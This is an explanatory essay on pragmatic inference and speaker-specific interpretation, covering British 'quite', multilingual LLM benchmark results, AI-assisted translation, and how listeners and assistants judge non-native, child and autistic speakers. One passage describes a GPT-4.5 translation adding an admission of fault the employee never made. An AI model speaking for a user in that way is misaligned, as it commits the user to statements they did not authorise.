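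| What the listener assumes about Amy | A little | Fairly | Extremely |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quite" softens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Quite" strengthens | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| "Quite" strengthens, and a modifier takes effort | 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| "Quite" strengthens, and informing counts double | 0 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

If Amy uses "quite" to soften but her friend hears it as strengthening, the friend assigns a probability of 0.31 to something Amy would never have described in those words, and rules out the possibility that the tips helped only a little.

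The last two rows keep the meaning of "quite" fixed. In the third row, the effort of adding any modifier cuts its appeal to a fifth. Someone who found the tips fairly helpful will then usually just say "helpful", so the extra word suggests stronger feeling. In the fourth row, someone who found the tips extremely helpful is more likely to say "very", so "quite" is better evidence that the tips were only fairly helpful.

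Machino and colleagues compared nine versions of the model to find out which settings differ between the countries. The version that fitted best let all of them differ: the literal meanings, the weight on informing, the weight on kindness and the effort. Using the same effort, or the same weight on informing, for both countries made the fit noticeably worse. Setting the weight on kindness to zero barely worsened the fit.

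The evidence for a difference in meaning is stronger than the evidence for differences in effort and informing. The version in which only the meaning of "quite" differed scored best on a measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily. British participants took "quite" as weaker only in negative descriptions such as "quite boring", which gives less support than one might expect to the familiar story about faint British praise. With praise, the clearer difference was that they took "very" as stronger.

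### Language models in English, Mandarin and Japanese

A language model trained mainly on English might do worse with the conventions of other languages. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin. The items cover irony, humour, metaphor, deceit, indirect requests, indirect yes-or-no answers, remarks that break one of Grice's maxims to make a point, and the coherence of two-sentence stories. The researchers based most of the items on English material, adapting its names, idioms and cultural references for Chinese readers. They wrote separate questions about dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*.

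| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 36% |

The four models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek and the three Qwens) averaged 67 per cent in English and 71 in Mandarin. The other four (Gemini and the three Llamas) averaged 66 per cent in English and 56 in Mandarin, so a test in English alone would not have shown the difference between the groups. Cao and colleagues suggest that the mix of languages in the training data may explain the difference, but they caution that a developer's country is hard to separate from everything else about a family of models. The Llamas account for nearly all of the second group's drop, since Gemini did about equally well in both languages.

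Every model did worse on the television dialogue than on the short items that researchers had written for testing. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the television questions, and most models scored below them. But Gemini scored higher than the English speakers on humour, irony and broken maxims. It also scored higher than the Mandarin speakers on humour and irony, but one point lower on broken maxims.

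When models were wrong, they chose the literal reading more often than people did. In the Mandarin irony questions, 76 per cent of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15 per cent of people's errors, though people made only about 20. Asking models to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering reduced the share of errors that were literal, while asking them to reason step by step slightly increased it. However, models that avoided the literal reading often chose another wrong answer.

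Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the scores probably understate what these models can do. PILAPS also tests whether a model knows the usual conventions of a language, but an assistant has to work out which conventions each user follows. Knowing that a user writes in English, for example, is not enough to tell what they mean by "quite".

Translation adds a second set of conventions to the task. Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from American employees to a supervisor, including the request for two more days. In one prompt they asked only for a translation into Japanese, in another they added that a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and in a third they also explained Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7.

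| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Translate only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Names the Japanese supervisor | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains the etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

With the plain prompt, the model kept first names and just added a polite suffix. When the prompt identified the reader, the model switched to family names, and with the full explanation it added job titles. The ratings improved, but only slightly, and the plain translations already scored well. Much of the gain in tone came from saying who would read the email. The raters were imagining themselves as supervisors, and GPT-4.5 is now an old model.

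The employee had asked for more time because a colleague had not yet updated an outdated dashboard. With the full explanation of etiquette, the translation added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". This is a conventional way to sound humble in Japanese, and the coders counted it as a successful adaptation. But it deserves more concern than Tenzer and colleagues give it, because the supervisor may read it as an admission of fault, which the employee never made. An AI system writing on someone's behalf shouldn't accept blame for them without asking.

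Mistakes can also happen in the other direction. Tenzer and colleagues describe a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by five and answers with a phrase that literally means "It is possible." They say that this may signal hesitation, whereas an American manager who reads a literal translation will probably expect the report at five. An agent that schedules a meeting based on that answer would make the same mistake. But the phrase can also be a straightforward yes, so a translator that always turned it into "probably not" would sometimes be wrong too.

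### Nationality as evidence about a speaker

Tenzer and colleagues propose that email programs offer a "culture-aware" switch, or profiles such as "Japanese workplace" and "U.S. workplace". Such a profile is useful when the system has no other information about the reader, but the system could wrongly treat the profile as a fact about the individual.

Even a small community can contain more than one way of talking. Keenan's 1974 study *Norm-Makers, Norm-Breakers* describes a hamlet of 24 households in Madagascar where people were supposed to avoid affronting anyone directly. Women often broke this norm. They dominated the situations that called for directness, while men dominated those where it was better to be indirect. A listener who had read only that Malagasy speakers are indirect would have been wrong about many of the women there.

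Conventions also change with what people are doing. Trobrianders presuppose true speech in lawsuits, in mourning formulae and when they count baskets of yams at harvest, but the same man may not vouch for his words over dinner. Machino and colleagues likewise suspect that they found so little effect of politeness partly because their model gave each country a single setting and averaged over regions and social classes.

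A listener can use nationality as a prior instead of a rule. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a British speaker uses "quite" to soften, and a 30 per cent chance that this one uses it to strengthen. In the bread example, the probability that "quite helpful" means extremely helpful is then 0.07, between the 0 and 0.31 that the two fixed assumptions give. The listener leans towards the softer reading without ruling out the stronger one, and can revise the 70 per cent after hearing how this person talks. (How far that lesson should carry over to the next British speaker is a separate question, as is how much allowance to make for someone speaking a second language.)

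*PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) describes a system that drafts replies to messages without inferring the right reply from a cultural label. Before writing, it marks each relevant detail, such as who will read the reply or whether a deadline is flexible, as observed, inferred or unknown. If an unknown detail could change the reply, the system asks the user one question.

The researchers compared its replies with those of two simpler systems. One just wrote a reply, and the other also had a general instruction to consider the relationship, the channel and the tone. Nine Chinese speakers ranked the replies to ten messages in Chinese, and three Japanese speakers did the same for matched messages in Japanese. A system that always came first would have an average rank of 1.

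| System | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Just writes a reply | 2.31 | 1.87 |
| Follows a general instruction | 2.08 | 2.17 |
| Marks details and may ask | 1.61 | 1.97 |

The Chinese speakers clearly preferred the system that could ask the user questions. Part of its advantage may have come from sometimes getting an extra answer from the user. The Japanese results show no reliable difference, but one would have been very hard to detect with only three raters.

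Both groups ranked the same system first for five of the ten messages. Where they agreed, it was mostly about handling facts and commitments correctly. They disagreed over how brief a reply should be, how firmly it should set limits, and how much it should explain. A system can find out whether a deadline is flexible by asking the user, but the user may not know how much explanation the recipient will want.

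## Non-native, young, autistic and other atypical speakers

A user who writes English as a second language tells a coding assistant, "Some of test are failing." From a fluent colleague, "some" would suggest that the other tests pass. This user may have meant the same, or may have written "some" without considering "all". The assistant can't tell which from the user's grammar.

Listeners face the same doubt with small children, people who have a language impairment, and anyone else whose command of the language seems uncertain. They may read meaning into an accidental choice of words if they draw the usual inferences, or miss something the speaker meant if they don't.

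### "The tall cup"

People normally say "the cup" when only one cup is in sight, so someone who says "the tall cup" suggests that there is a shorter one too. This inference depends on what people usually say. People often mention a cup's colour even when there is only one cup, so "the yellow cup" doesn't suggest another, whereas "the yellow banana" suggests a banana of another colour.

Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, tested whether listeners still infer a contrast from an adjective when they have reason to doubt the speaker. They tracked the eye movements of 31 people following recorded instructions such as "Pick up the tall cup." The table held a tall cup, an even taller pitcher, and other objects, which included a short cup on half of the trials. Until listeners hear "cup," "the tall" could refer to the cup or the pitcher.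 But if there is a short cup, they can guess that the speaker means the tall one, since the pitcher would need no adjective.

About half the participants heard an ordinary speaker. The others had three reasons to doubt the speaker:

- The researchers told them that the speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems.
- The speaker sometimes made mistakes, such as calling a toothbrush a "hairbrush" or naming a place on the table that didn't exist.
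- The speaker added needless adjectives in 197 of the 234 cases where a plain noun would have done.

With the ordinary speaker, the short cup led people to look more at the tall cup and less at the pitcher. It made no difference with the doubtful speaker. Listeners who heard the doubtful speaker looked at the two tall objects just as quickly, so they still understood "tall" literally but did not infer why the speaker had used it.

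(For adjectives of size, the difference between the two speakers was clear across participants but not across the ten sets of objects. The result was firmer for adjectives of material, as in "the glass mug", where the short cup's equivalent reduced looks at the wrong object only when the speaker was ordinary.)

Hesitations work in a similar way. In experiments by Hans Rutger Bosker and colleagues, which Wu and Cai describe, listeners looked towards the object with the harder name, such as a sewing machine rather than a hand, when a native speaker said "uh", but not when a non-native speaker did. Listeners also expect a speaker who says "salt, uh, I mean" to go on to something closely related to salt, but they expected this less when the speaker had a stutter. That seems reasonable because a person who stutters may pause before any word, although "I mean" still signals a correction.

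### Whether odd behaviour is enough

Listeners are rarely told about a speaker's impairments, so it matters whether they adjust based on the speaker's behaviour alone. Grodner and Sedivy followed their main experiment with a second one, with 55 people, in which the odd speakers used too many adjectives but made no mistakes, and nobody mentioned an impairment. Listeners still drew the inference, though less clearly for one of the speakers. After the main experiment, participants had often remarked on the wrong names but hardly ever on the extra adjectives.

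Gardner, Dix and colleagues (2021), in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, got a different result. They repeated the original experiment on a computer with 48 students and found the same pattern. Then 24 more students heard the odd speaker with no mention of an impairment. This speaker usually said too much, but sometimes said too little ("the doll" when there were two) or used the wrong noun. These students showed no sign of the inference, and didn't differ reliably from those told about the impairment. The inference was already missing on the first test sentence, after only nine or ten over-long descriptions, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

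In Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019), *Information Integration in Modulation of Pragmatic Inferences During Online Language Comprehension*, it took far more odd descriptions to change how listeners interpreted the speaker. Twelve rounds of them, followed by a longer series in which the speaker mostly talked normally, had no effect on 108 students. The researchers then ran 300 rounds in which 93 per cent of the speaker's descriptions were too long or too short. The effect of having a contrasting object, like the short cup, shrank by about three quarters but did not disappear. In a third experiment, they also told listeners that the speaker had an impairment, and the effect fell to about zero. But the effect had been smaller to begin with, so it dropped by about the same amount as in the second experiment, and it isn't clear that mentioning the impairment contributed anything.

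The speakers in these studies were odd in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. Gardner and colleagues' participants watched a video of a man saying things like "the small, spotted ladybug" when there was only one ladybug on the screen. Ryskin and colleagues' speaker said "the small square" where "the square" would do. People rated this kind of instruction 4.83 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.88 for instructions with no surplus words, so listeners had little reason to treat it as a sign of incompetence.

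### What listeners carry over to other words

A listener who notices that someone says "the cake" when there is a big cake and a small one might conclude that the speaker avoids the words "big" and "small", avoids adjectives altogether, or gives too little information. In *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016) tried to determine which of these conclusions listeners draw. Participants heard one speaker who said "the big cake" in such cases and another who said only "the cake". They then read new instructions and guessed which speaker had produced each one.

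Participants attributed instructions with new adjectives, such as "tall" or "skinny", to the first speaker about 84 per cent of the time, just as they did with "big" and "small". A more telling test used "the green bottle" when both bottles were green, so the adjective didn't show which bottle was meant. Participants attributed this instruction to the speaker who had never used an adjective 68 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent when the researchers had asked them to attend to clarity. Most had evidently learned that this speaker gave too little information.

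Participants did not reach the matching conclusion about a speaker who gave too much information. After hearing somebody say "the big cake" when there was only one cake, they split almost evenly over who would use a new adjective, whether or not the description was needlessly long. In another version, participants easily told the wordy speaker from the concise one, so they had noticed the difference. About 23 per cent found the wordy speaker clearer and more helpful.

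This asymmetry makes sense because 30 to 50 per cent of speakers added adjectives they didn't need in the studies of ordinary speech that Pogue and colleagues cite, so an unneeded adjective is weak evidence about a speaker's competence. Leaving out a necessary one is rarer in simple tasks like these and is stronger evidence. However, the task measured what people expected a speaker to say, not how they would interpret it.

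### Sins of omission

A foreign accent can also make people more forgiving of a speaker's omissions, even if they only read about the accent. In *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers*, Fairchild and Papafragou gave American participants a short biography of a student and a list of sentences she had supposedly said. The student was either Emma, who came from Boston and had a strong Boston accent, or Yuqi, who came from China and had a strong Chinese accent. Some of the sentences were true but said too little, such as "Some people have noses with two nostrils." Participants rated how much sense each sentence made, from 1 to 5.

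A second experiment added Peiyao, who also came from China but had no Chinese accent. In a third, the speaker knew all the facts and corrected herself: "Some of the investments lost money. In fact, they all did."

| Average rating | Boston accent | From China, no accent | From China, strong accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" for "all" (114 people) | 2.85 | | 3.02 |
| "Some" for "all" (180 people) | 2.66 | 2.73 | 2.86 |
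| "Some", corrected to "all" (110 people) | 2.53 | | 2.98 |

Participants were more lenient towards Yuqi, but not reliably so towards Peiyao, so coming from China was not enough to make people lenient. Fairchild and Papafragou think people took Yuqi's accent as a sign of how well she spoke English. Plainly false sentences got no better ratings when Yuqi said them, and ordinary true ones got about the same. In the first two experiments, the leniency raised ratings by at most a fifth of a point, and even Yuqi's sentences were rated well below ordinary true ones, so the inference was weaker but still present.

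The people who rated Emma lowest were the most lenient towards Yuqi by comparison. Fairchild and Papafragou infer that people who notice what a speaker could have said also consider whether she was able to say it. They may be right, but Emma's rating is part of both measures, so anyone who happened to rate her unusually low would look lenient towards Yuqi even if they treated both women alike.

Ratings of how much sense a sentence makes don't show why people forgave it, so Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou asked directly in *Pragmatics and social meaning*. In their scenario, a friend wants a snack, and Emma or Yuqi looks into a refrigerator containing bananas, apples and pears and says, "There are bananas and apples." The researchers asked 126 people why she didn't mention the pears.

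| Explanation | Emma | Yuqi |
|---|---|---|
| She had trouble with the word | 8% | 41% |
| She didn't see, recognise or remember them | 32% | 35% |
| She was hiding them, for example to keep them | 27% | 13% |
| She was being polite, saving face or had another reason | 33% | 11% |

People attributed Yuqi's omission to inability 76 per cent of the time and Emma's 40 per cent of the time. Nearly all of that difference came from the possibility that Yuqi didn't know the word "pears". In later experiments, people were also more willing to give a second chance to a teacher who had left something out if the teacher was a non-native speaker.

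The friend in the story can't see into the refrigerator and has to decide whether there are any pears. Suppose the friend starts with even odds, and anyone who sees pears and knows the word mentions them nine times in ten. When Emma doesn't mention pears, the probability that there are any falls to 0.09. If there is a 40 per cent chance that Yuqi doesn't know the word, her not mentioning pears lowers the probability only to 0.32, so her silence is much weaker evidence against pears.

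The same reasoning gives a different result for "all", one of the first words people learn in English. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the speaker doesn't know "all", the probability rises only from 0.09 to 0.10. A learner who says "some" almost certainly knows the word "all". They may still not have thought about what "some" suggests, but an accent is poor evidence of that, because many people who have spoken excellent English for thirty years still have a strong accent.

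### When leniency turns into not listening

Listeners are often fairly good at judging when to be lenient. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Edward Gibson and colleagues in which people heard odd sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter." Listeners were more likely to assume that a "to" was missing if the speaker had a strong foreign accent. But the accent made no difference when the sentence needed two changes to make sense instead of one.

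Listeners also know which mistakes to expect. English speakers of Spanish often get a noun's gender wrong but seldom its number. In a study by Sendy Caffarra and Clara Martin, both kinds of error normally produced a brain response in Spanish listeners that researchers associate with repairing a sentence. When the speaker was British, gender errors did not produce this response, and number errors still produced it, but later.

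An experiment by Shiri Lev-Ari (2015), which Wu and Cai also describe, shows how leniency can go wrong. Listeners followed spoken instructions to click on pictures. They first clicked on a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa Claus, so they had reason to expect another imaginary figure. The next instruction was "click the ferry", and in the local dialect "ferry" sounds the same as "fairy". The screen showed a ferry and a mermaid, but no fairy.

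The speaker was either a native speaker or a non-native speaker who had made typical learners' mistakes while introducing the task, such as saying "there have" instead of "there are". When the speaker said "fairy", listeners clicked on the mermaid more often if the speaker was non-native, even though there was also a picture of a fairy. They apparently thought the speaker had called a mermaid a fairy by mistake.

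A listener doesn't need much prejudice to reach this interpretation. Suppose the theme makes them 90 per cent sure that the next picture will be the mermaid, and anyone who means the ferry will say "ferry" 95 per cent of the time. If a native speaker would call a mermaid a fairy one time in fifty, the probability of the mermaid after hearing the word is 0.16. If the listener thinks a non-native speaker would do so one time in five, it is 0.65. So the error may be in the guess of one in five rather than in the listener's arithmetic. Saying "there have" shows that a speaker makes grammatical mistakes, which is only weak evidence that they would confuse the words "fairy" and "mermaid".

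Listeners with better working memory shifted their gaze towards the mermaid more than the others did. Wu and Cai argue that this looks more like an effort to predict the speaker than like trouble understanding the accent. Other work suggests that listeners pay less attention to a non-native speaker's words. According to Fairchild and Papafragou, earlier studies by Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar found that people were worse at remembering a non-native speaker's sentences and at noticing when a word in them had changed.

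The people who heard about the tall cup and those who clicked on the mermaid both discounted what a speaker said, but in different ways. The first group stopped asking why the speaker had said "tall" but still looked for something tall, while the second replaced a word that already fitted. Leniency becomes a failure to listen when a general impression of the speaker leads the listener to override words that make sense as they stand.

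The coding assistant would be doing the equivalent of keeping "tall" if it accepted that tests are failing but left open whether all of them are, which it can check by running them. It would be doing the equivalent of the mermaid if it decided that this user must have meant the configuration because most users that week had asked about configuration files.

### Children

Adults expect small children to choose their words less carefully. In the first experiment in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, 79 people played a game like the one with the random computer program, except that they believed a person had sent the messages. The message "red" fitted both a red square and a red triangle, but only the triangle had a message of its own, so a careful sender would use "red" to mean the square. Participants divided 100 points between the shapes according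 to which one they thought the sender meant.

They gave the square an average of 70.8 points when they believed an adult had sent the message, and 57.3 when they believed a four-year-old had. An even split between the two red shapes would be 50. In the cover story, though, the child was writing to an alien, and people might expect an alien to be bad at taking hints. The researchers repeated the experiment without the alien, with 160 people, and the difference remained but shrank to roughly 7 points.

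A few participants explained their bets by the sender's abilities. One allowed a 25 per cent chance that the child had gone by colour alone, and several gave the triangle a share equal to the chance that the sender hadn't thought it through. That share is too large, because even a sender who picks true messages at random would say "red" twice as often for the square as for the triangle. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the sender is like this, and the sender is otherwise careful, the triangle should get 11 points. People can easily discount a speaker's message too much, even when their estimate of the speaker is reasonable.

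No child actually sent these messages, so the experiments show what adults believe about four-year-olds, not whether those beliefs are correct. Adults also don't discount everything a child says. In a study by Hanlin Wu and colleagues, Mandarin speakers heard somebody use one word for an object and later switch to a less usual synonym, as if from "bucket" to "pail". The listeners' brains responded more strongly to the unexpected word when the voice was a child's. They seem to have expected children to keep using the same word.

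### Misunderstanding in both directions

The speaker in Grodner and Sedivy's experiment had "an impairment that caused language and social problems", and people often describe autism in much the same terms. If that description is enough to make listeners stop looking for a reason behind someone's words, they may miss hints that an autistic person intends.

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012) that non-autistic people are often just as bad at imagining what an autistic person thinks and feels as the reverse. Researchers had usually attributed misunderstandings between the two groups to autistic people's difficulty in imagining other minds. Milton attributed them to the two groups' different experiences and expectations, and called this the double empathy problem. The problem is not quite symmetrical, since autistic people have had to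 learn how the majority communicates, while the majority has seldom had to learn how autistic people do.

Suppose an autistic colleague says "the small brown dog" when there is only one dog, because they like to describe things exactly. A listener would be wrong to look for a second dog, but also wrong to decide that the colleague's adjectives never mean anything and ignore them when there are two dogs and the colleague is saying which one bites.

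If Milton is right, autistic people should communicate well with each other, and mixed pairs of autistic and non-autistic people should do worse than matched pairs. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested both predictions in 2020 using chains of eight people. A researcher told a story to the first person in each chain, who told it to the second, and so on. Details survived about equally well in chains of autistic people and chains of non-autistic people, but were lost faster in mixed chains.

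The first study had only nine chains, three of each kind. A larger study by Crompton and colleagues in 2025, with 311 people, found no difference in how much information got through the three kinds of chain, although people still tended to prefer partners from their own group. The first prediction has held up better than the second. Autistic adults passed on information as well as anyone else in both studies, which is evidence against the idea that they are simply worse at communicating. But the larger study does not support the idea that mixed pairs lose more information.

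Retelling a story is also a limited test of the theory. The teller tries to say everything, so the listener has little to infer. A pair could do well at the task and still misread each other's hints. The participants were adults who could take part in a spoken task, so the findings may not apply to the many autistic people who speak little or not at all.

Some of the difficulty may come from manner rather than wording. Noah Sasson and colleagues reported in 2017 that non-autistic people formed worse first impressions of autistic adults than of other adults when they saw or heard them, but not when they only read a transcript of the speech.

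## Tracking what one speaker knows and how far their omissions can be trusted

A listener can only guess from a speaker's age or accent what people of that kind usually know and how carefully they usually speak. Wu and Cai regard such categories as the default starting point, and people rely on them when they have no better information. In one study that Wu and Cai cite, children who did not know how accurate two speakers had been preferred to learn an object's function from the one with a native accent, although both had demonstrated it silently.

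After a few exchanges, the listener has evidence about what this person knows and how far their omissions can be trusted. Estimating the two separately helps, because a user may know a project thoroughly but leave things out carelessly, or misunderstand the project but choose every word with care.

### Estimating what someone understands

Tutoring programs have to work out what a student knows from a series of right and wrong answers. A common method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994. As the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) describes it, the standard version assumes that a student either has or has not learned a skill. The program can't observe this directly, so it keeps a probability and updates it after each answer. It needs four numbers:

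- the probability that the student had already learned the skill at the start
- the slip rate, or how often someone who has learned the skill still gets an answer wrong
- the guess rate, or how often someone who hasn't learned it gets an answer right anyway
- the learning rate, or how likely the student is to learn the skill at each step

An assistant could use the same method for a technical term. Take the user who wanted to reinstall a Python package when the program was running in the wrong environment, and suppose the assistant wonders whether they know the term "virtual environment". It starts at 0.5, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. If $L$ means that the user understands the term, $S$ is the slip rate and $G$ the guess rate, then after one correct use

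$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(L)(1 - S)}{P(L)(1 - S) + (1 - P(L))\,G} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.82$$

If the user had misused the term instead, the calculation would be

$$P(L \mid \text{misuse}) = \frac{P(L)\,S}{P(L)\,S + (1 - P(L))(1 - G)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.11$$

Using a term correctly multiplies the odds that the user understands it by 4.5, and misusing it divides them by 8. Misuse is stronger evidence here because people who understand a term seldom get it wrong, while people who don't understand it sometimes get it right. One correct use and one misuse, in either order, lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.36.

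The last step accounts for learning. If the assistant explains the term after the misuse, and one in four users who don't know the term would learn it from the explanation, the probability that the user knows it rises from 0.11 to 0.33. Without this step, the assistant would keep treating the user as if it had never explained the term.

These numbers can depend heavily on the program's assumptions. *BEAGLE* (2026), a system in which a language model plays a student learning to program, starts each skill at 0.10, with a learning rate of 0.25, a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.20. It labels a skill "unknown" below 0.3 and "mastered" at 0.7 or above. With these settings, two correct answers are enough to move a skill from unknown to mastered, since the first raises the estimate to 0.51 and the second to 0.87.

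That may be reasonable for exercises, but an assistant in a conversation should probably assume a higher guess rate. A user can copy "virtual environment" from an error message or the assistant's last reply without understanding it. If half of those who don't understand the term would still use it correctly, one correct use raises the probability that the user understands it from 0.5 to only 0.64. A term the user brings up unprompted is better evidence.

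Tutoring programs have other advantages over an assistant. Software such as *pyBKT* (2021) can estimate the slip, guess and learning rates from the records of earlier students, because each exercise has a right answer. To do the same for conversation, somebody would have to check what a large number of users had really understood. A tutor can also set an exercise on any skill, whereas a user may never have a reason to say "virtual environment", and this is no evidence either way. (*BEAGLE* makes a similar allowance, leaving an estimate unchanged when its simulated student has no access to the concept.)

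The standard model also makes simplifying assumptions that matter for conversation. According to *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025), it treats skills as independent and assumes that people never forget. So if a user discusses virtual environments, the model's estimate of whether they know what a package is would not change, though anyone who can discuss virtual environments almost certainly knows. Later versions, such as the one in *StanBKT* (2026), add a probability of forgetting. As *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) explains, the usual method also applies the same slip and guess rates to everyone. But someone writing in a second language may misuse a term they understand, and an assistant that assumes a slip rate of 0.1 will underestimate what they know.

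### Expertise from wording and typing

An assistant could instead estimate a user's general level of expertise from each message. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tested whether looking at how people type, as well as what they write, improves the estimate. They recruited 40 people, mostly university students, with backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business. Everyone used a chatbot to research a task in each of the three subjects, so most spent much of the time outside their own field. Before each answer, they rated their expertise on that question from novice (1) to expert (5).

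The system gave a language model, GPT-4.1, a question's text and a summary of how the person had typed each word. The summary covered how long they held each key, the gaps between keys, typing speed and backspace use. The model also received ten earlier examples from the same person, each with their own rating. The table shows the average difference between the model's estimates and people's ratings.

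| Method | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.60 |
| Best of four earlier methods | 1.16 |
| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Wording only | 0.49 |
| Wording and typing | 0.40 |

Wording provided most of the information about a user's expertise, but typing patterns helped the model correct some mistakes. People with more expertise generally typed technical terms faster and with more regular timing. One computer science student asked the chatbot to tell them everything about two methods of scheduling tasks. The model took this for a novice's request for an overview when it had only the wording, but correctly answered "expert" when it also had evidence that the student had typed the technical terms quickly and evenly. Typing alone was misleading in another case, because a chemistry beginner had typed a question about spectroscopy fluently.

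Park and colleagues emphasise that their system made 66 per cent less error than the best earlier method, but the earlier methods are a weak baseline. People rated themselves as novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, so a program that always answered "novice" would have an average error of about 0.95 on the whole set, lower than any of the earlier methods. The system's error is about 58 per cent lower than that program's, which is still a large improvement.

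The ten examples probably explain part of this result. Each person asked about 32 questions, and the model had already seen that person's ratings for nearly a third as many. When it explained its estimate for the chemistry beginner, it started from that person's earlier ratings. It did worse when the examples came from other people, as they would for a new user.

People did seem to prefer answers adjusted to their expertise. In a follow-up, 16 of the participants rated three answers to each of their earlier questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers that ignored expertise averaged 3.59, those based on the system's estimate 3.98, and those based on the person's own rating 4.01. The last two averages were not reliably different. If asking people to rate their own expertise works just as well, the main advantage of estimating it is that they don't have to stop and answer.

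The ratings measure what people think they know, and someone who is wrong about a subject may also misjudge how well they know it. Typing also depends on tiredness, the keyboard and physical disability, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, and recording it raises privacy concerns. They also found that people's ratings rose and fell within a session as they became familiar with a topic or ran into something new. So even a good estimate soon goes out of date, and it doesn't show whether an otherwise expert user knows a particular term.

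### Trusting what someone leaves out

Knowing a user's expertise doesn't settle what they mean by leaving something out. Suppose a user says "run the tests" without saying which ones. The default reading is that they mean the same tests as last time. This reading is right 95 per cent of the time for a reliable speaker, who leaves out only what the listener can recover, and a third of the time for an unreliable one.

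The assistant starts with a probability of 0.8 that this user is reliable. The chance that the default reading is right is then

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.83$$

Now it runs the same tests as last time, and the user says that they meant the others. The probability that the user is reliable becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{2}{3}} = 0.23$$

The table shows how the two estimates change after this failure and after further successes.

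| What has happened | User is reliable | Default reading right next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| One success | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| One failure | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| One failure, one success | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| One failure, two successes | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| One failure, three successes | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A single failure greatly lowers the probability that a speaker is reliable, and it takes three successes in a row to undo the drop. This follows from the assumption that reliable speakers almost never fail. If they failed one time in five, the same failure would lower the probability only to 0.55. An assistant that overestimates how consistent careful people are will lose trust in them too quickly.

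As in the block game, the failure is a reason to doubt only the user's omissions, so if they next ask for "the login tests", the assistant should run the login tests. But if the user didn't know that the project had two sets of tests, they left nothing out on purpose, and the assistant should revise its estimate of what they know rather than its trust in their omissions.

The calculation also assumes that reliable and unreliable speakers leave things out equally often. If unreliable speakers do so more often, each omission is slight evidence of unreliability, even before anything has gone wrong. That is why the developer who said only "staging" seemed slightly less reliable than before.

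### People and a literal speaker

People adjust their trust in a similar way. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had people play a reference game with two simulated partners and told them nothing about how either partner chose messages. Mayn's *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (2026) gives the fuller account, with 97 people in the analysis.

In a typical round, the display included a red triangle and a blue triangle, and the partner sent "triangle". The partner could have sent "blue" but had no message for "red", so a careful sender would mean the red triangle, as in the earlier games. The pragmatic partner always did, while the literal partner chose at random among the true messages and so meant the blue one a third of the time. Participants chose an object, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and then saw which object the partner had meant. Each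 partner sent 24 ambiguous messages and eight clear ones.

People grew more confident over the rounds with the pragmatic partner, but with the literal partner they increasingly chose the red triangle with low confidence. This was sensible because the red triangle was still right two thirds of the time. Naszádi and colleagues found no such change for the clear messages, so people hadn't simply become less sure of everything the literal partner said.

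Telling people that a sender chooses its messages at random doesn't convince all of them. In *Not as rational as RSA predicts*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues report that six of the 79 people who played with a random computer program still expected it to choose its messages sensibly.

Mayn also examined which rounds people learned from. Both kinds of partner have to send "triangle" for the red triangle, because no other message is true of it, so these rounds are no evidence of how carefully a partner chooses. Yet people became slightly more confident after them. Sending "blue" for the blue triangle is mild evidence of care, because a random sender would have sent "triangle" half the time, but people did not become reliably more confident after those rounds. Mayn concludes that people judged partners by whether their own reading had worked, perhaps because it takes effort to see the game from the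 partner's side.

Another explanation is that the only real difference between the partners in this experiment was how often the careful reading turned out right, and people learned from that difference. Both partners sent the same number of ambiguous messages and the same number of clear ones. Each also sent only three messages of the "blue" kind, which isn't much to learn from.

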